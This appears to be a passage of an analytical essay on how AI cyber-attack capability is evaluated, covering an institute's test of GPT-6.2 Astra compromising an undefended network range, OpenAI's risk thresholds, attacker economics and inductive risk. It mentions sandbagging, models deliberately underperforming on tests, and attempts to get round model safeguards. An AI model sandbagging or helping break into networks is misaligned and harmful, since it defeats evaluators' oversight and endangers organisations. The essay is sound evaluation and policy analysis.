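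A model that solved Zero Energy 78 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of solving it twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more reliable than that on this network. But every run was on the same network, so we can't infer what share of other companies' networks the model could break into.

### What made the attack easier

The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. This matters for judging what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is a sensible way to test the model itself. A model can refuse a task that it is capable of completing.

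A model's safeguards may also fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people or programs tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's other protections, including programs that monitor what users ask for, may stop some of the rest.

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. The AI Security Institute had said that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

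A setup error in the range also gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than the institute had intended, though they still had no passwords or other login details. The institute describes this starting point as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in, though also less to search.

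GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the favourable conditions alone can't explain why the Astra models succeeded. The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger text budget or different prompts, so Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than the Astra models' successes are that they have it.

### Hardened but undefended

Zero Energy was a hardened network, meaning its owners had removed known weaknesses and limited what an intruder could reach. But it was undefended, because it had no people to notice an intruder and act.

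Testing companies rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools. That time matters because a guard may arrive before a burglar finishes. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice the attack, but the test did not measure whether a team would have noticed.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Astra scored 100 percent to Sol's 94 on simulated network attacks, 100 to 85 on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52 to 51 on evading detection. Judging by these tasks, the newer model was better at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden.

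Irregular also concluded that the capabilities it observed were not enough for successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This appears to contradict the institute's result for the same model. But Irregular's targets may have been harder than Zero Energy, the institute's models had a head start, and the two organisations may have given the model different tools or budgets. If the difference came from tools or budgets, the institute's result should count for more, because a success under one set of conditions is enough on Harding and Sharadin's definition. If it came from the targets or the head start, both results can be right, and "hardened" is too vague for Irregular's claim.

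The institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than they did in the test. This is reasonable for networks like Zero Energy, since nothing suggests the models were near their limit there. But the result can't be a floor for monitored networks, where the same models might do worse.

We can conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably compromise at least one hardened network that nobody is monitoring, if it starts with some internal access. This is much stronger evidence of capability than breaking into a badly protected network, but it falls far short of showing that the model can break into any company. In the next version, the institute plans to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. This would show how much the setup error helped, but only a test with a security team could show how well the models do against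 one.

### OpenAI's thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which define how dangerous a model's capabilities must become before the company takes particular precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. The table paraphrases the thresholds.

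| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
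| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (exploits of flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) against many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, told only the general goal, it can plan new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out "end-to-end", or from start to finish.

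OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, three months before the institute published its test. Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These are only two systems, and the threshold requires "many". Astra also scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol.

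The AI Security Institute said its own results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, in particular the condition about new attacks on hardened targets. It observed both models doing what it calls "original and experimental security research", including testing hypotheses and building their own tools. This is good evidence that the attacks were novel. The evidence that they were "end-to-end" is weaker, because the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

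Neither condition requires the model to avoid detection or beat a security team, so the lack of defenders doesn't count against the rating. However, OpenAI has elsewhere described High, the lower level, as including meaningful help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions.

None of the thresholds includes a success rate, either. They use words like "meaningful" and "reasonably", so the evaluator has to decide how much is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online post, criticizes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague. It also criticizes the word "automating", because a model could make human attackers far more dangerous long before it could replace them.

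### How little success an attacker needs

Suppose an agent could break into one company in a hundred. A business that used it to test its own security would probably learn nothing. But a criminal who didn't care which company he robbed could run the agent against a thousand companies and expect about ten break-ins. If each attempt cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, he would pay about $16,800 per break-in.

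Harding and Sharadin remarked that the required reliability depends on the capability. Attackers need less reliability because they can try again, and each independent attempt raises the chance of at least one success. They can also look for the easiest target, whereas a customer wants the agent to work on the job she has.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who seem to do this. The National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Models that would fail on Zero Energy can therefore help attackers harm organisations that neglect basic security.

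An attacker may also have skills that the model lacks. If the model can't get into a network from outside but can do the rest, someone who already has access could supply the missing step. On this view, the setup error made the test more like an attack by a person and a model working together. The High threshold for biology and chemistry is explicitly about how much a model adds in such a partnership, compared with what a novice could do with the tools of 2021.

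These advantages are smaller for some attackers. A failed attempt can alert the security team, which may then block the next one, so attempts on the same company aren't independent. A spy who wants one particular company's secrets also can't move on to an easier target, so an agent that succeeds against one company in a hundred is almost as useless to him as it is to the honest customer.

### Inductive risk

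An evaluator who has decided what success rate would be dangerous must still decide how much evidence she needs that a model has reached it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared a batch of belt buckles with a drug that might contain a toxic ingredient. We should demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

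An evaluator who misses a dangerous capability may let a company release the model without adequate safeguards. A false alarm can also do harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defense. If a miss would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile on average whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 1 percent.

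*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows OpenAI acting on incomplete evidence. On 7 August, nearly a month before it rated Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. A customer deciding whether to buy an agent would need stronger evidence that it works.

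One can object that this confuses what a system can do with what we should do about it. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network doesn't depend on how much damage the break-in would cause. Richard Jeffrey made a similar objection to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. On this view, the institute should publish its results and let governments and companies weigh the consequences.

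The reply is that inductive risk affects when we should act on a claim, not whether the claim is true. OpenAI's August announcement fits this reply well because OpenAI took precautions without saying that Astra had the capability, and made that stronger claim only when it had more evidence.

Harding and Sharadin's remark needs a different answer, because it makes having a capability depend partly on the consequences of failure. A 1 percent success rate might be enough to say that a system can break into company networks, but far too low to say that it can do company accounts. Evaluators can avoid this difference by stating the rate. Whether a system breaks into 1 percent of networks like those tested doesn't depend on the consequences, and people who care about different consequences can all use the result.

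Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the consequences of error also affect decisions scientists make before they have results to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the poison dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous.

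Evaluators of AI systems also face borderline cases. A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The success rate is 100 percent without that run and 92 percent if it counts as a failure. The institute had a good reason to leave it out, and the choice hardly matters here.

It could matter much more if a model were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework says that evaluators should then either overcome the sandbagging or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. An upper bound is useful for safety because its errors are mostly false alarms, but a customer would be foolish to rely on one when buying an agent, since the agent may do much worse.

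So the consequences of mistakes can influence the reported figures as well as the decision that follows. The reply to the objection still holds, since the model's true success rate stays the same. But evaluators should say how they treated borderline runs and whether a figure is a best estimate or an upper bound. Otherwise a reader who weighs those consequences differently can't tell how cautious the figure already is.

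### Thresholds that a company expects to meet

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress. The company can meet it by either observing such a speed-up or expecting one. In a November 2026 filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

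Every claim about a capability goes beyond what anyone has observed. We call a glass fragile before it breaks, and we might say that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a network slightly different from Zero Energy. But the glass and the model already exist, and we could test them. Anthropic's expectation was partly about models it had not finished making. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, those would be different models, so a forecast about them is not a claim that any current model has a capability.

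One could answer that the threshold applies to the company rather than to a single model. Anthropic's staff, computers and existing models together might already speed up progress, even if no current model could alone. The reference to the overall rate of progress fits this reading better than the reference to future models does. Anthropic would need evidence of what this combination can do now to support this answer.

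A simpler reading is that the statement is a forecast that triggers precautions. Taking precautions doesn't imply that the capability already exists, just as a town may evacuate before a flood arrives. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waited until it had observed a dangerous capability might not have them ready in time.

OpenAI's framework deals with the same problem differently. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, which the framework calls a leading indicator. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The leading indicator gives an earlier warning because it doesn't require months of very fast progress first, but it is still a testable claim about a model.

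A forecast is harder to check. If Anthropic's next models speed up research less than it expected, its forecast will have been wrong, though the precautions may still have been reasonable given the risk. If a company says only that it has "met" a threshold, readers may think it has tested a model and found the capability. The company should say whether it means a current or future model and, if a future one, roughly when it expects the capability to appear.
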